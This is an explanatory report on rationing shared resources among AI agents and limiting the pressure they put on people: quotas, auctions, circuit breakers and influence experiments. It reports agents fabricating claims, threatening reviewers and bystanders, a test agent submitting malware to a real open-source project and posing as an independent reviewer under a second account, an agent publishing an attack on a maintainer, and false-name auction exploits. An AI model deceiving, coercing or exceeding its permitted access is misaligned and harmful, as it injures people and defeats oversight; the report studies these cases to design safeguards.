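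Agents overused the resource by 22% more when they couldn't communicate. Adding a sentence to each agent's memory, saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, increased survival by four months on average. The researchers wanted to test the moral question "What if everybody does that?", but the sentence also told the agents the sustainable amount, so some of the benefit may have come from not having to calculate it themselves.

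### What newer models do

GPT-4o is now an old model. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025) largely replicated the original results and found that models trained to reason did better than general models of similar size.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight more recent models in a modified fishery. Each of the five agents needs 7 tons a round to survive, for a total of 35. In some runs the agents could also write rules as short programs and vote on them. The table shows how often all five agents survived 12 rounds, with each percentage based on 40 runs.

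| Fishery | Catch it can finally sustain | Without rules | With the agents' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 50 | 52.5% | 75% |
| Tight | 32.5 | 5% | 5% |
| Too small | 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

The improvement in the plentiful fishery was not statistically significant once Rehm corrected for six comparisons. Scarcity had a much clearer effect. The tight fishery starts full and shrinks, so all five agents in a group could have survived by saving some of the early catch, but hardly any group managed it. GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded in every run of the plentiful fishery and failed after eight rounds in every run of the tight one.

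Agents can also take too little from a shared resource. Without rules, groups running Mistral Large 3 never overfished the plentiful lake, but on average fewer than two of the five agents survived because the others caught too little to live on. Rationing therefore has to ensure that each agent gets enough, as well as prevent overuse.

Giving the group a reserve of 100 tons raised its success rate in the undersized fishery from 2.5% to 27.5%. All five agents survived in 10 of the 11 successful runs. Letting the models reason at length before acting produced the same success rate, but every successful group had voted out at least one member. The success rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a group kept all its members.

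*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) found a similar threshold when four copies of the same model shared an energy reserve. Each copy had instructions to keep its own electricity supply going and could reduce its own demand, but the copies couldn't communicate. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved the reserve when demand was at or below its maximum refill rate. When demand was 20% above that rate, all three overdrew the reserve, and by rounds 5 to 7 it had dropped below the level at which it refills fastest.

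The researchers also calculated that purely self-interested agents who valued each round 5% less than the one before would have sustained the reserve. The models behaved as if they discounted future rounds by more than 5%. So the failure looks more like impatience than selfishness, and telling agents to be kinder to one another might not fix it.

Some forms of organisation do help. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) found that groups did best on both welfare and survival when they elected a leader's policy. But those groups were small, and their members faced the same problem together. The 1,000 agents on the gym's site work for different people and never meet, so the gym would be unwise to wait for them to agree on a limit.

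### Quotas

When Rehm's agents could write their own rules, nearly half of their proposals were caps on the catch. Most online services do something similar, and a common method is the *token bucket*. The service keeps a bucket of tokens for each account. Every request uses up one token, and the service refuses or delays a request when the bucket is empty. New tokens arrive at a steady rate until the bucket is full. If it holds B tokens and gains r a minute, the most requests an account can make in T minutes is

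B + r × T

An account that gains 10 tokens a minute and can hold 50 can send at most 50 + 10 × 60 = 650 requests in an hour. The 50 stored tokens let it send a short *burst* of requests. A strict limit of 10 in any minute would allow almost as many requests over the hour, but it would block somebody who opens 30 pages at once and then spends ten minutes reading them.

The bursts can cause trouble when they coincide. If 200 agents all start work at nine o'clock with full buckets, they can send 10,000 requests at once, although their combined steady rate is only 2,000 a minute. The service can avoid this by adding a larger bucket shared by all automated accounts, or by asking operators to start their agents at random times.

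Requests also differ in how much computing they need. Searching Wikidata can take far more than serving a page that Wikimedia has already stored near the reader. A quota that counts both as one request will either let through too many searches or refuse harmless page views. A better quota would deduct, say, 1 token for a stored page and 20 for a search.

A token bucket limits how fast an agent can make requests, but not how much it can hold. Marcus's agent needs only one request to book a meeting room for a whole day, so it could take every room for a month without running out of tokens. A separate cap on how much an agent can hold at once, such as two future bookings, would prevent this.

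The quota also has to change with the supply. In GovSim, each agent can sustainably catch 10 tons when the lake holds 100 tons, but only 8 tons when it holds 80.

Quotas suit services whose users need roughly similar amounts, because the service provider doesn't have to find out how much each user values a request. The provider must still identify who is making requests, since one party can open many accounts. Wikimedia's rule of thumb is to give higher limits to users with stronger identification, which gives honest agent operators a reason to identify their agents.

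Quotas waste capacity when needs differ widely. A researcher may run out of requests in the first hour while thousands of other accounts leave theirs unused.

### Prices

Pricing a shared resource lets a user get more of it by giving up something else. Ideally, each user would pay for the loss their use imposes on others, so that an agent would use the resource only when its user gained more than everyone else lost.

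Suppose a tennis club has two evening slots left. Agent X's user values the pair at $10, and agent Y's user values it at $9. Neither user has any use for a single slot. X wins and pays $9, because Y's user would have gained that much if X had not taken part, and X's user ends up $1 better off.

Economists call this rule the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism*. In general a winner pays

what the others could have gained without the winner − what they gain with the winner present

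which here is 9 − 0 = 9. X's own bid decides whether X wins but does not change what it pays, so neither agent can gain by misstating its user's value. If X's user really valued the pair at 8, a bid of 10 would win but lose the user a dollar.

Now suppose Y drops out, and Z and W each want one slot, which Z values at 6 dollars and W at 5. Together they gain 11, so they win instead of X. Without Z, X would get both slots, for a gain of 10. With Z present, W gains 5 and X gains nothing, so Z pays 10 − 5 = 5. By the same reasoning, W pays 10 − 6 = 4. The club receives 9 dollars for slots that X would have bought for 10.

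This rule is easy to abuse. If Z and W agree to bid 10 each, either bid alone matches X's. Neither then appears to impose any loss on the others, so both get their slots for free. One agent with two accounts could do the same. The mechanism is therefore safer when the bidders are unlikely to know each other.

The charge also does not compensate anyone. In the first example, Y's user loses the slots and the club keeps the 9 dollars. If the club gave that money to Y's user, Y would have an incentive to exaggerate its bid and raise X's price. Operators who harm others could also pay afterward, through legal liability.

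Auctions like this suit scarce, valuable slots, where the gain from finding the right user outweighs the effort of bidding. For page views, a fixed charge for heavy use is more practical. Wikimedia expects organisations that reuse its content to support the infrastructure according to how much they use it. It keeps ordinary reading free and sells high-volume access through its Wikimedia Enterprise service.

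### Whether prices favour the rich

People with more money can bid more for the same benefit. X's user may value the tennis slots at 10 dollars because 10 dollars means very little to them, while Y's user needs the exercise after an operation and can spare only 9. The mechanism gives the slots to X's user, and by its measure this is the best outcome.

Wikimedia's paid-access deals with Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and others have drawn a similar complaint. *Quo Vadis, Crawlers?* describes paid access as a way to make heavy use sustainable, but *Mining the commons* compares the deals to enclosure, the process by which landowners fenced off shared land for private profit. The comparison seems strained as long as anyone can read and download the content at a moderate rate for free. It would be much stronger if Wikimedia lowered the free limit to sell more access.

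*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), written mainly by researchers at Google DeepMind, instead proposes giving every user the same starting amount of a currency that agents can spend on shared resources such as computing power or priority in a queue. If each member of the tennis club received 100 credits a month, Y's user could bid 60 for the evening slots and do without other popular times. A high bid would then reflect how much a user wanted those slots compared with others, rather than how rich the user was.

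The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. A division of resources passes his *envy test* if no one would prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. Suppose Priya pays 60 credits for the large room and keeps 40, while Marcus pays 30 for two small rooms and keeps 70. If Marcus could have had the large room for 60 and chose not to, he has no reason to envy her.

Equal budgets handle differences in wealth well, but they leave several other problems. For one, the loss-based charge can fail the envy test. Z paid 5 for a slot and W paid 4 for an equally good one, so Z would prefer W's deal. A single price of 5 would remove the envy, but W would then pay more than the loss it imposed.

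Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent also has an advantage. Agents with 100 credits to last a month must predict next week's prices, and the better forecaster will get more for its user. Simple auctions with few rounds reduce this advantage but don't remove it.

Equal budgets also don't help people who have no agent or don't want one to bid for them. Tomašev and colleagues accept that these people would need another mechanism. The tennis club could keep some slots out of the auction and assign them by lottery.

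People with equal budgets may have unequal needs. Since 2005, Feeding America, a network of American food banks, has let its members bid for donated food with an internal currency, and it gives more of that currency to food banks that serve more people in need. This is evidence that artificial budgets can work in practice, although human staff, not AI agents, designed and first used the system. It also suggests that whoever runs such a market should start with equal budgets and adjust them for need.

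### How separate an agent market can be

Budgets stay equal only if people can't buy more credits. Tomašev and colleagues discuss this in terms of *permeability*, which is how far an agent market and the human economy can influence each other. An agent shopping with its user's credit card is in a fully permeable market. A market in room credits that employees can't exchange for money is much less permeable.

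No useful agent market can be completely sealed off from the wider economy, because the agents are trying to obtain real rooms, holidays or computing time. But if users can buy each other's credits, their budgets soon become as unequal as their savings. A ban on selling credits would help, though one user could still buy another lunch in return for a room. This is one reason why Tomašev and colleagues treat a market's permeability, or how open it is to the wider economy, as the result of many people's choices, which no single participant controls.

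They also worry that a crisis could spread. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading helped drive American share prices down and back up within minutes. If agents traded only in a separate currency, a similar collapse might disrupt a day's room bookings without affecting anyone's savings. Tomašev and colleagues expect an unplanned and highly permeable market to develop by default instead.

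The paper is a proposal and includes no experiment showing that equal budgets or a separate currency would work for AI agents. The case for trying it is strongest within one company or club, where the operator knows the members and can issue one budget to each, which nobody can do on the open web.

### Circuit breakers

Quotas and prices deal with ordinary scarcity. They may react too slowly when something goes suddenly wrong, which is when a circuit breaker is useful. The most familiar ones halt stock markets in stages. In the United States, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 share index during the day stops trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% stops it for another 15, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. (The first two apply only until 3:25 in the afternoon.)

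The gym could set similar stages for cancellations. If members normally cancel 40 places an hour, the software might slow automated requests at 80, refuse automated cancellations at 160, and refuse all cancellations and alert the staff at 400. This would stop an agent from emptying a waitlist, but it would not have stopped Andrew's agent, which cancelled only one place.

The operator has to weigh needless halts against missed runaway agents. Suppose a needless halt costs members 200 dollars in missed bookings, and a runaway agent that nobody stops costs them 5,000. A low threshold that causes ten needless halts a month and catches every runaway costs 2,000 dollars a month. A high threshold that causes one needless halt a month but misses a runaway every four months costs 200 + 5,000 / 4 = 1,450 dollars a month, so it is better. If a missed runaway cost 10,000 dollars, the high threshold would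 cost 2,700 dollars a month and the low one would be better.

Applying limits in stages makes the thresholds easier to set. Slowing requests for a few minutes harms hardly anyone, so the first threshold can be low, but a complete halt needs a much higher one.

Trading halts can backfire when their thresholds are too low and too close together, as China's stock exchanges found in January 2016. They introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and a halt for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Both were triggered on the first day. On the fourth day, trading ended within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the system that evening. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the second halt could trap them. Agents could similarly send more requests as a threshold approaches, and an agent that already holds a good slot might even benefit from triggering a halt that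 prevents others from booking.

Another American rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to check orders before they reach the market. Under Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in November 2010, these brokers must set a credit or capital limit for each customer in advance and reject any order that would exceed it. They must also reject orders that look like duplicates or whose price or size suggests a mistake. The broker generally has to control these checks directly, so customers can't turn them off.

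Requiring a check doesn't guarantee that a firm has a good one. In August 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The following year, the SEC fined it $12 million for inadequate controls, in the agency's first case under the rule.

The rule is still a useful model for agents because it limits each customer before their orders can affect anyone else. A company that hosts agents could cap how much each may spend, book or send in an hour. But every order on an American exchange has to come through a regulated broker, whereas anyone can connect an agent directly to a website.

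### Signs that a limit is failing

An average success rate can hide users who get nothing. If the gym's site accepts 95% of requests, the refused 5% might be a few excess checks by every agent, or every request from 50 of its 1,000 members. The gym should record how often it accepts each member's requests, and compare members who have agents with those who don't.

Hoarding can be detected by comparing what agents reserve with what their users use. An agent that books 20 slots a month for a user who uses 4 has kept 16 from other people, even if it never exceeded a quota. Quotas can encourage hoarding when people expect to lose any allowance they don't use. A small deposit, returned when users turn up, would discourage it.

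The hardest failure to notice is when a limit on one service shifts agents' traffic to another. InternetUA reports that some of the agents Wikimedia linked to OpenAI tried to fetch data from other sites through Etherpad, a note-taking tool Wikimedia provides for its volunteers. The attempts failed, but if the agents were trying to avoid restrictions elsewhere, those restrictions had shifted traffic to Wikimedia.

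Bots can also pass as human readers. An apparent surge of readers from Brazil in May 2025 turned out to be bots built to look human, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*. Automated requests might therefore appear to fall after an operator introduces a quota because the same programs have come back disguised as readers. It is safer to check whether the total load on the servers fell too.

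## Limiting the pressure an agent can put on people and other agents

A quota limits how much an agent can take for its user, but it doesn't stop the agent from getting other people to give up what they have. If Priya has booked the large room for Tuesday and Marcus wants it, his agent can ask hers for it. Asking is usually much better than taking the room, because Priya can refuse. But her agreement counts as consent only if his agent obtained it fairly.

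### Persuasion, deception and coercion

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, separate three kinds of influence by how each one changes the target's decision.

*Persuasion* uses information, arguments or perspectives to lead the target to prefer the requested action. Marcus's agent might explain that he has twelve guests and the small rooms seat six. *Deception* makes the target believe something false. The agent might falsely claim that the large room is closed for repairs on Tuesday. *Coercion* makes refusing worse for the target through threats and penalties. The agent might file a complaint about Priya with her manager and threaten to file another.

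Only persuasion leaves Priya free to decide on the facts and to refuse without penalty. Her agreement gives Marcus no right to the room if the agent deceived her about what is really happening, or if she agreed only because it coerced her with a penalty.

Persuasion can be unfair too, since Smith and colleagues count flattery and the exploitation of mental shortcuts as forms of it. Some threats are also acceptable. A buyer's agent may threaten to go to another seller, because the buyer has the right to do so. As with delegation, it helps to ask whether the principal would be entitled to carry out the threat personally. Marcus would not be entitled to file a false complaint himself, so his agent may not threaten to file one.

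### How the researchers tested agents on each other

In each of the study's five settings, one agent (the influencer) tries to change what another (the target) does. In the first three, the target reviews a request that has a definite fault and must approve or reject it.

- **Privacy review.** An agent seeks approval for a product feature that breaks European data protection law, such as a dashboard that scores employees on their Slack activity.
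- **Code review.** An agent submits code with a hidden flaw, such as login tokens that somebody on the same machine could reproduce about a quarter of the time.
- **Methodology review.** An agent submits a report on impulsiveness in dogs. The report leaves out an analysis promised in advance and states that nothing departed from the plan.
- **Scheduling.** Two assistants negotiate a meeting time for their users.
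- **Research.** Two AI researchers share a forum, and one tries to draw the other away from its topic.

In the baseline runs of the three reviews, the influencer made its request and accepted the reviewer's decision. Reviewers approved about 8% of these requests. In the other runs, the influencer was told to win approval by persuasion, deception or coercion. For coercion, it also had tools for filing reports against the reviewer or making trouble for a named human in the scenario, such as a young scientist whose tenure depended on the publication. Six models acted as influencers and three as reviewers.

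Smith and colleagues calculated the effect in two ways. The first estimate uses only runs in which the influencer attempted the assigned kind of influence and followed its other instructions. The second uses every run, including those in which the influencer refused, so it measures the effect of giving an agent the instruction. For example, if half the agents refused to threaten anyone and left approval unchanged, while the other half raised it by 12 points, the first estimate would be 12 points and the second would be 6.

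| Kind of influence | Rise in approval when attempted | Rise in approval when instructed |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 35.5 points | 31.2 points |
| Persuasion | 17.7 points | 18.9 points |
| Coercion | 15.0 points | 5.7 points |

The right-hand column is more reliable evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers chose which instruction each agent got. The agents that went on to attempt coercion may have differed from those that didn't. A calculation that adjusts for such differences broadly agreed with the left-hand column for persuasion and deception, but put coercion at 9.5 points, or about 6 after another correction, so the 15.0 figure is probably too high.

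### False claims and threats in the reviews

The instructions for persuasion forbade inventing facts, but 57% of the persuasion runs in the three reviews contained a false claim, compared with 3.5% of the baseline runs. Telling an agent to persuade honestly therefore doesn't ensure that it will. The runs with false claims produced 62% of the approvals. The estimate for attempts excludes those runs and is nearly as large, so honest argument evidently works too.

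When the researchers questioned the influencers afterwards, the influencers admitted making false statements in only about a third of the persuasion runs that contained a false claim. Some of the false claims in the other runs may have been honest errors, but the reviewer still received false information.

When reviewers rejected a request after a threat, they mentioned the coercion 80% of the time and usually added that it had not affected their assessment. When they approved one, they never gave the threat as a reason. Threats almost always came with arguments, which may have convinced the reviewers or, as Smith and colleagues suggest, may have let them give in to the threat without appearing to.

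Attempted coercion raised approval by around 30 points in two of the three reviews and had no detectable effect in the third, the privacy review. The written policy for the code review, one of the two affected, stated that business pressure was irrelevant to the seriousness of a flaw, so telling a reviewer to ignore pressure is evidently not enough by itself.

The models differed most in how readily they made threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 made them in nearly every coercion run, and in 64 to 91% of runs they used a tool that put the named human, a bystander with no say in the review, at greater risk. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never made threats, and Sonnet refused 95% of its coercion tasks. Opus and Kimi each won approval in 18% of runs, so Kimi's threats seem to have helped it little.

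### Scheduling and research

The scheduling test is closer to Priya and Marcus's situation because neither side has authority over the other. Each user's preferred hour conflicts with something important in the other's calendar, and only one hour suits both.

| Influencer's instructions | Won its preferred hour | No meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Represent the user fairly | 2.7% | 0% |
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% |
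| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% |

Nearly all the fair negotiations ended in a compromise. Persuasion won better hours but lost so many meetings that the influencer's average score hardly changed. (The coercion runs mistakenly stopped after 8 messages instead of 12, so more of them might otherwise have ended in a meeting.)

The scores measure only the influencer's outcome, so they understate the harm. Whenever the influencer got its preferred hour, the other user had to give up an hour that was already booked. This happened in about 70% of runs with deception, compared with 3% under fair negotiation.

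A target that resisted argument could still be deceived. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up the hour in 53% of deception runs but only 1% of persuasion runs, where it usually offered a compromise instead.

In the research test, both agents studied how a weaker AI model can help train a stronger one. The influencer had a hidden instruction to redirect its colleague using only forum posts, without inventing facts. This raised the share of runs in which the colleague substantially changed direction by 21.4 percentage points. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to redirect another copy of itself, the share rose by more than 62 points. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.1 Fast were also effective, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had little or no effect.

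So a model that refuses to threaten may still be very good at steering others. This result is also the hardest to turn into a rule, because the forum posts contained no threats and few fabrications, and their main fault was their hidden purpose.

### How far the results can be trusted

Smith and colleagues point out that an agent would have the power to punish its reviewer only if oversight were badly designed, which they consider unrealistic where the stakes are high. They tested only pairs of agents, and their samples for individual pairs of models were small enough that they could have missed moderate effects. They also didn't control for whether the models recognised they were being tested.

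The reviewers may have been unusually easy to influence, because they ran with extended reasoning switched off while the influencers had it on. AI graders judged most of what happened in the conversations. An audit found that 23% of the statements the graders had flagged as false were wrongly flagged, and the researchers corrected for the main kinds of error. Human raters agreed with the graders on 75% of the main judgments, but with each other on only 68%.

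I trust the order of the three effects more than their sizes. Deception ranked first in all three reviews and in the scheduling test, despite large differences between models.

### AI against expert human persuaders

People may be no harder to influence than software. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again.

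The AI systems moved opinion 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did, and 5.6 points further than the best performers in a persuasion tournament. They beat professional fundraisers by 5.9 points and elite debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had helped choose the topics, had spent about eight paid hours on research and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000.

In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity for years.

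The AI systems' advantage over the debaters seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, their advantage over debaters who had since received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero. With these limits, the AI systems also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

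The total number of those claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. This matches the results on deception between agents, and it is a reason not to rely on the recipient to notice false claims.

The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants were paid volunteers who typically talked for 14 minutes. Few strangers would give an agent that much time, so the experiments are better evidence of what an agent can do in a conversation than of how many minds it could change.

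### Two open-source maintainers

The agents in these experiments had instructions to influence somebody. In July 2026, an agent tried to do this without being told to during one of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s cybersecurity test runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions in those tests came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and most were part of one sustained effort.

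A Mythos 5 agent was given the task of breaking into a simulated network. It wrongly believed that a real open-source project called myNetwork was connected to the target, and it used the name miraholt31 to submit a code change containing malware. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) describes how a student, Sinan Can Demir, then warned the maintainer.

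The agent altered the code, argued with Demir and kept urging the maintainer to accept the change. It then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer of the code. In an August post, Willison (2026) reproduces a page of AISI's technical report that includes a summary of the model's reasoning. According to the summary, the model planned to delay the second account's comment "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated".

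Demir did not know he was arguing with software, and he doubted his conclusion because two people seemed to disagree with him. He settled the question by running the code in an isolated environment and evaluating it with Claude's help. The maintainer rejected the change. Reuters (2026) reports that GitHub, which hosted the project, suspended the fake personas.

AISI had made some tasks look impossible by mistake. It had also given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks. It can't say whether the agent understood that the people were real, and it found no resulting harm. But it had not asked the agent to deceive anyone, and it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

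The other case is the hit piece mentioned at the start of this report. In February 2026, an AI agent using the account crabby-rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. According to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*, the task was open only to human contributors. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

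In a later post, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, Shambaugh reports that the person behind the agent came forward anonymously and described it as a social experiment. The operator had switched between several companies' models, so no company could see everything the agent did. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack. Because the operator is anonymous, outsiders can't easily check how much a person steered it.

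The attack came after Shambaugh's decision and did not reverse it. But it puts pressure on later decisions, because any maintainer who has read about the case knows that rejecting an agent's code can lead to a public attack by name.

### Removing the means to punish a reviewer

The simplest response to coercion is to give an agent no tools it could use to penalize whoever reviews its work. It shouldn't be able to file performance reports on a reviewer, change the reviewer's deadline or ask for a different reviewer.

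Nobody seems to have directly tested withholding tools that an agent could use to pressure people or other agents. In Smith and colleagues' reviews, only the coercion runs had such tools, but those runs also had different instructions, so comparing them with the other runs doesn't isolate the tools' effect. Withholding the tools might change few decisions, given how often reviewers disregarded threats. The better argument for it is that it would have protected the named humans from three models that were quite ready to harm them. It would also interfere little with an agent's work, because the agent can submit that work and argue for it without the tools.

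If an agent has a genuine complaint, for example that a reviewer has ignored a request for weeks, it can tell its principal, who can decide whether to take the matter further.

Publishing is harder to control because anyone can start a blog. A deployer could require a person's approval before an agent publishes anything about a named individual. This rule is only a proposal, and it depends on the approver's judgment. The operator who left the matplotlib agent running for six days might well have approved its post.

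### Checking claims against independent records

Since deception had the largest effect, reviewers most need a source of facts that the influencer doesn't control. In the experiments, deception worked even though reviewers could read the relevant policy and the submission, and the code reviewer could run a security test that exposed the flaw. Making these checks available is therefore not enough, and the process has to require them. For code, that could mean blocking approval of a change until the security test has passed.

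Some claims have no record to check. In the code review, some approvals followed deception that included no provably false claim. Most of these rested partly on statements that the influencer could not have known were true, such as which traffic a company's servers would admit, and the reviewer then repeated them as fact. Under a sensible rule, an agent would give no weight to a claim that neither side can verify. Nobody has yet tested that rule or a mandatory check in these settings.

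When agents schedule meetings, the calendar service could confirm which hours are free without revealing what is booked in the others. This would stop an agent from inventing a conflict, but the agent could still exaggerate how important a meeting is.

Demir's experience is the best real example of an independent check. He became less sure while arguing with the two accounts, then resolved the matter by running the code. Journalists need to check independently too. As Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Ars Technica covered his case using AI-fabricated quotations and later admitted it. The publication would have caught the mistake if it had asked him about the quotations.

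### Disclosing the agent and its principal

An agent that contacts someone should disclose that it is an AI system and who it is acting for.

Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Their own experiments don't settle the question, because participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. A label can still let people decline the conversation or apply their own rules, as the matplotlib project did.

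Naming the principal is still only a proposed way to limit pressure, but the matplotlib case shows why it is worth doing. Willison thought the code was clearly AI-generated, so the missing information was whose agent it was. With the principal's name, Shambaugh could have asked that person to take the post down.

A rule that relies on the agent's own word would not have helped with the AISI agent, which invented people. The platform would have to verify the principal, and Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still have to fill. (Using many false identities to create apparent agreement raises further problems, which the next section takes up.)

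### Using only the channels that recipients have opened

Under the proposed rule, an agent may contact people only where they have indicated that they accept that kind of message from that kind of sender. For example, a project that accepts code changes has not invited an agent to look up its maintainers and email them at home.

This rule would have forbidden the emails that the AISI agent sent to developers under false names, and it would have required the matplotlib agent to leave alone a task reserved for humans. It would not have stopped the malicious code change, which arrived through the proper channel, or the blog post, which did not require contacting anyone.

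I know of no controlled test of such a rule. AI Village adopted a similar one after its Christmas emails, but it was responding to complaints rather than running a test. The main difficulty is enforcement, because the AISI agent could create email addresses and GitHub accounts for itself. The deployer therefore has to restrict which sites the agent can reach. AISI is now building finer network controls into its cybersecurity tests and will require a reason for granting internet access.

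### Capping attempts and slowing messages

In the reviews, the baseline runs ended at the reviewer's first decision, while the other runs continued after a rejection. The influencer could have up to four chances. If each reply were an independent draw with the baseline's 8% chance of approval, four of them would give

1 − 0.92⁴ ≈ 28%

which is a rise of 20 points without any skill at all, slightly more than the whole effect of persuasion. Replies are not really independent, since a reviewer who has just rejected something will usually do so again. The coercion runs also allowed repeated attempts, and their overall rise was only 5.7 points. Persistence therefore probably explains much less than 20 points, but the study can't show how much.

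In a pilot of the research test with one pair of models, the target changed direction in 20% of 15 short runs and 64% of 207 runs that were twice as long. An agent seems to have more influence when it has more opportunities to exert it, though 15 short runs are too few to say how much more.

A cap on repeated requests would make a rejection final unless the agent brings new evidence that the reviewer can check. The cap should apply no matter who reviews the request, so that the agent can't start again with someone who doesn't know about the first rejection. The exact effect of such a cap is untested.

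Slowing and shortening an agent's messages has much better support. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this on people, and it removed the AI systems' advantage over coached debaters. The agent is still about as persuasive as a skilled human, which is considerable. I would apply these limits to agents that try to change strangers' minds, but not to an agent that someone has asked for a long explanation.

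### Whether these limits block useful correction

Agents often need to change each other's minds, such as when a reviewer misreads a policy or a research agent follows a hopeless idea. An agent that could not argue would be a much less useful colleague. Smith and colleagues consider harmful persuasion especially hard to guard against because the same ability has so many legitimate uses.

Most of the limits survive the objection. An agent can correct a mistake without being able to punish anyone. Checking claims favors agents that are right, and disclosure doesn't weaken a good argument. The rule on channels could block a useful warning from a stranger, as Demir was to the maintainer, so any project or company that adopts it should keep a channel open for problem reports.

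The objection is strongest against a cap on attempts, because the first rejection may be wrong. Persuasion raised approval of faulty requests from about 8% to about 26%, so it reversed roughly a fifth of the rejections. Suppose reviewers reject 100 requests and 10 of those rejections are mistaken. Unlimited argument would get at most 10 good requests approved, along with about 18 of the 90 bad ones. If both kinds of error are equally serious, unlimited argument does more good than harm only when more than one rejection in six is mistaken.

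That calculation uses a rate from one set of simulated reviews and assumes that arguing always gets a good request approved. The study can't supply a better figure because every request in its reviews was faulty, so it could measure how often influence leads a reviewer into error but not how often it corrects a reviewer's mistake. A fairer test would include both sound and faulty requests and compare the two rates.

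The exception for new evidence should preserve most useful corrections. An agent gets another hearing if it can point to an overlooked line in the policy, but not if it only repeats itself more forcefully. Slower messages do have a drawback. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI systems, people's ratings of how much they had learned fell by nearly 12 points.

The scheduling test also suggests that agents can cooperate well without pressuring each other. The baseline agents stated their users' preferences accurately and nearly always found an hour that suited both. When one agent had instructions to hold out and persuade, more than a third of the meetings never happened.

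## Limiting reach through copies, false identities and shared content

Suppose a website uses a token bucket like the one described earlier to limit each agent to 650 requests an hour. Someone who runs twenty agents can make 13,000 requests an hour, twenty times the allowance the site intended, without any agent exceeding its limit.

An agent can also gain more influence than a per-agent limit is meant to allow when many other agents use text, memories or tools it left behind, or when an early lead in money or reputation helps it gain a larger lead. A quota on requests does little to prevent either, because the agent may have made only a few requests.

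### Bidding under two names

A company may have honest reasons to run twenty agents. It commits a Sybil attack only if it passes them off as independent parties. False identities have an obvious benefit in a vote, but they can also be profitable in an auction.

In the earlier example of the tennis club's two evening slots, X's user valued the pair at 10 dollars and Y's user valued it at 9, so X won and paid 9. Suppose Y opens a second account and bids 9 dollars for one slot under each name. The pricing rule treats the two names as different people and charges each winner the value the other bidders lose because of its presence.

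1. The two single-slot bids add up to 18, which beats X's 10, so each name gets a slot.
2. Without the first name, the club would have given both slots to X, for a gain of 10.
3. With the first name present, the other bidders gain 9, all of it from the second name's slot.
4. The first name therefore pays 10 − 9 = 1, and by the same calculation so does the second.

Y's user pays 2 dollars for a pair of slots worth 9, and the club receives 2 dollars instead of 9. The slots also go to the user who values them less.

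The trick can backfire. If X's user valued the pair at $17, Y's names would still win, but each would pay $17 − $9 = $8, so Y's user would spend $16 on something worth $9. If Y's bids stay the same, Y profits only when X bids less than $13.50. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) gives one example in which false names help the bidder and one in which they hurt. An agent that can withdraw its bids after seeing the result avoids most of that risk. *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012) analyses this tactic. A deposit that bidders lose if they withdraw would discourage it.

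The problem is older than AI agents. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* credits Sakurai and colleagues with pointing it out in 1999. The paper also proves that false names can't help when the other bidders' combined valuation has diminishing returns, so that each extra item adds no more value than it would have added to a smaller bundle. A club whose members each want single slots would therefore be fairly safe. X breaks the condition because its user values the first slot at nothing and the second at 10.

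Making false names harder to get is usually better than redesigning the auction. According to *Optimal Mechanism Design for Agents with DSL Strategies* (2022), any auction that is proof against false names does poorly on total benefit when the bidders know each other's valuations.

### Accounts and owners on Moltbook

On Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, one person could register many agents with almost no effort. The cloud security company Wiz examined the platform's exposed database in January 2026 and found 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each (*Hacking Moltbook*). The platform did not limit how fast someone could register new agents, and it could not tell whether an "agent" was software or a person with a script.

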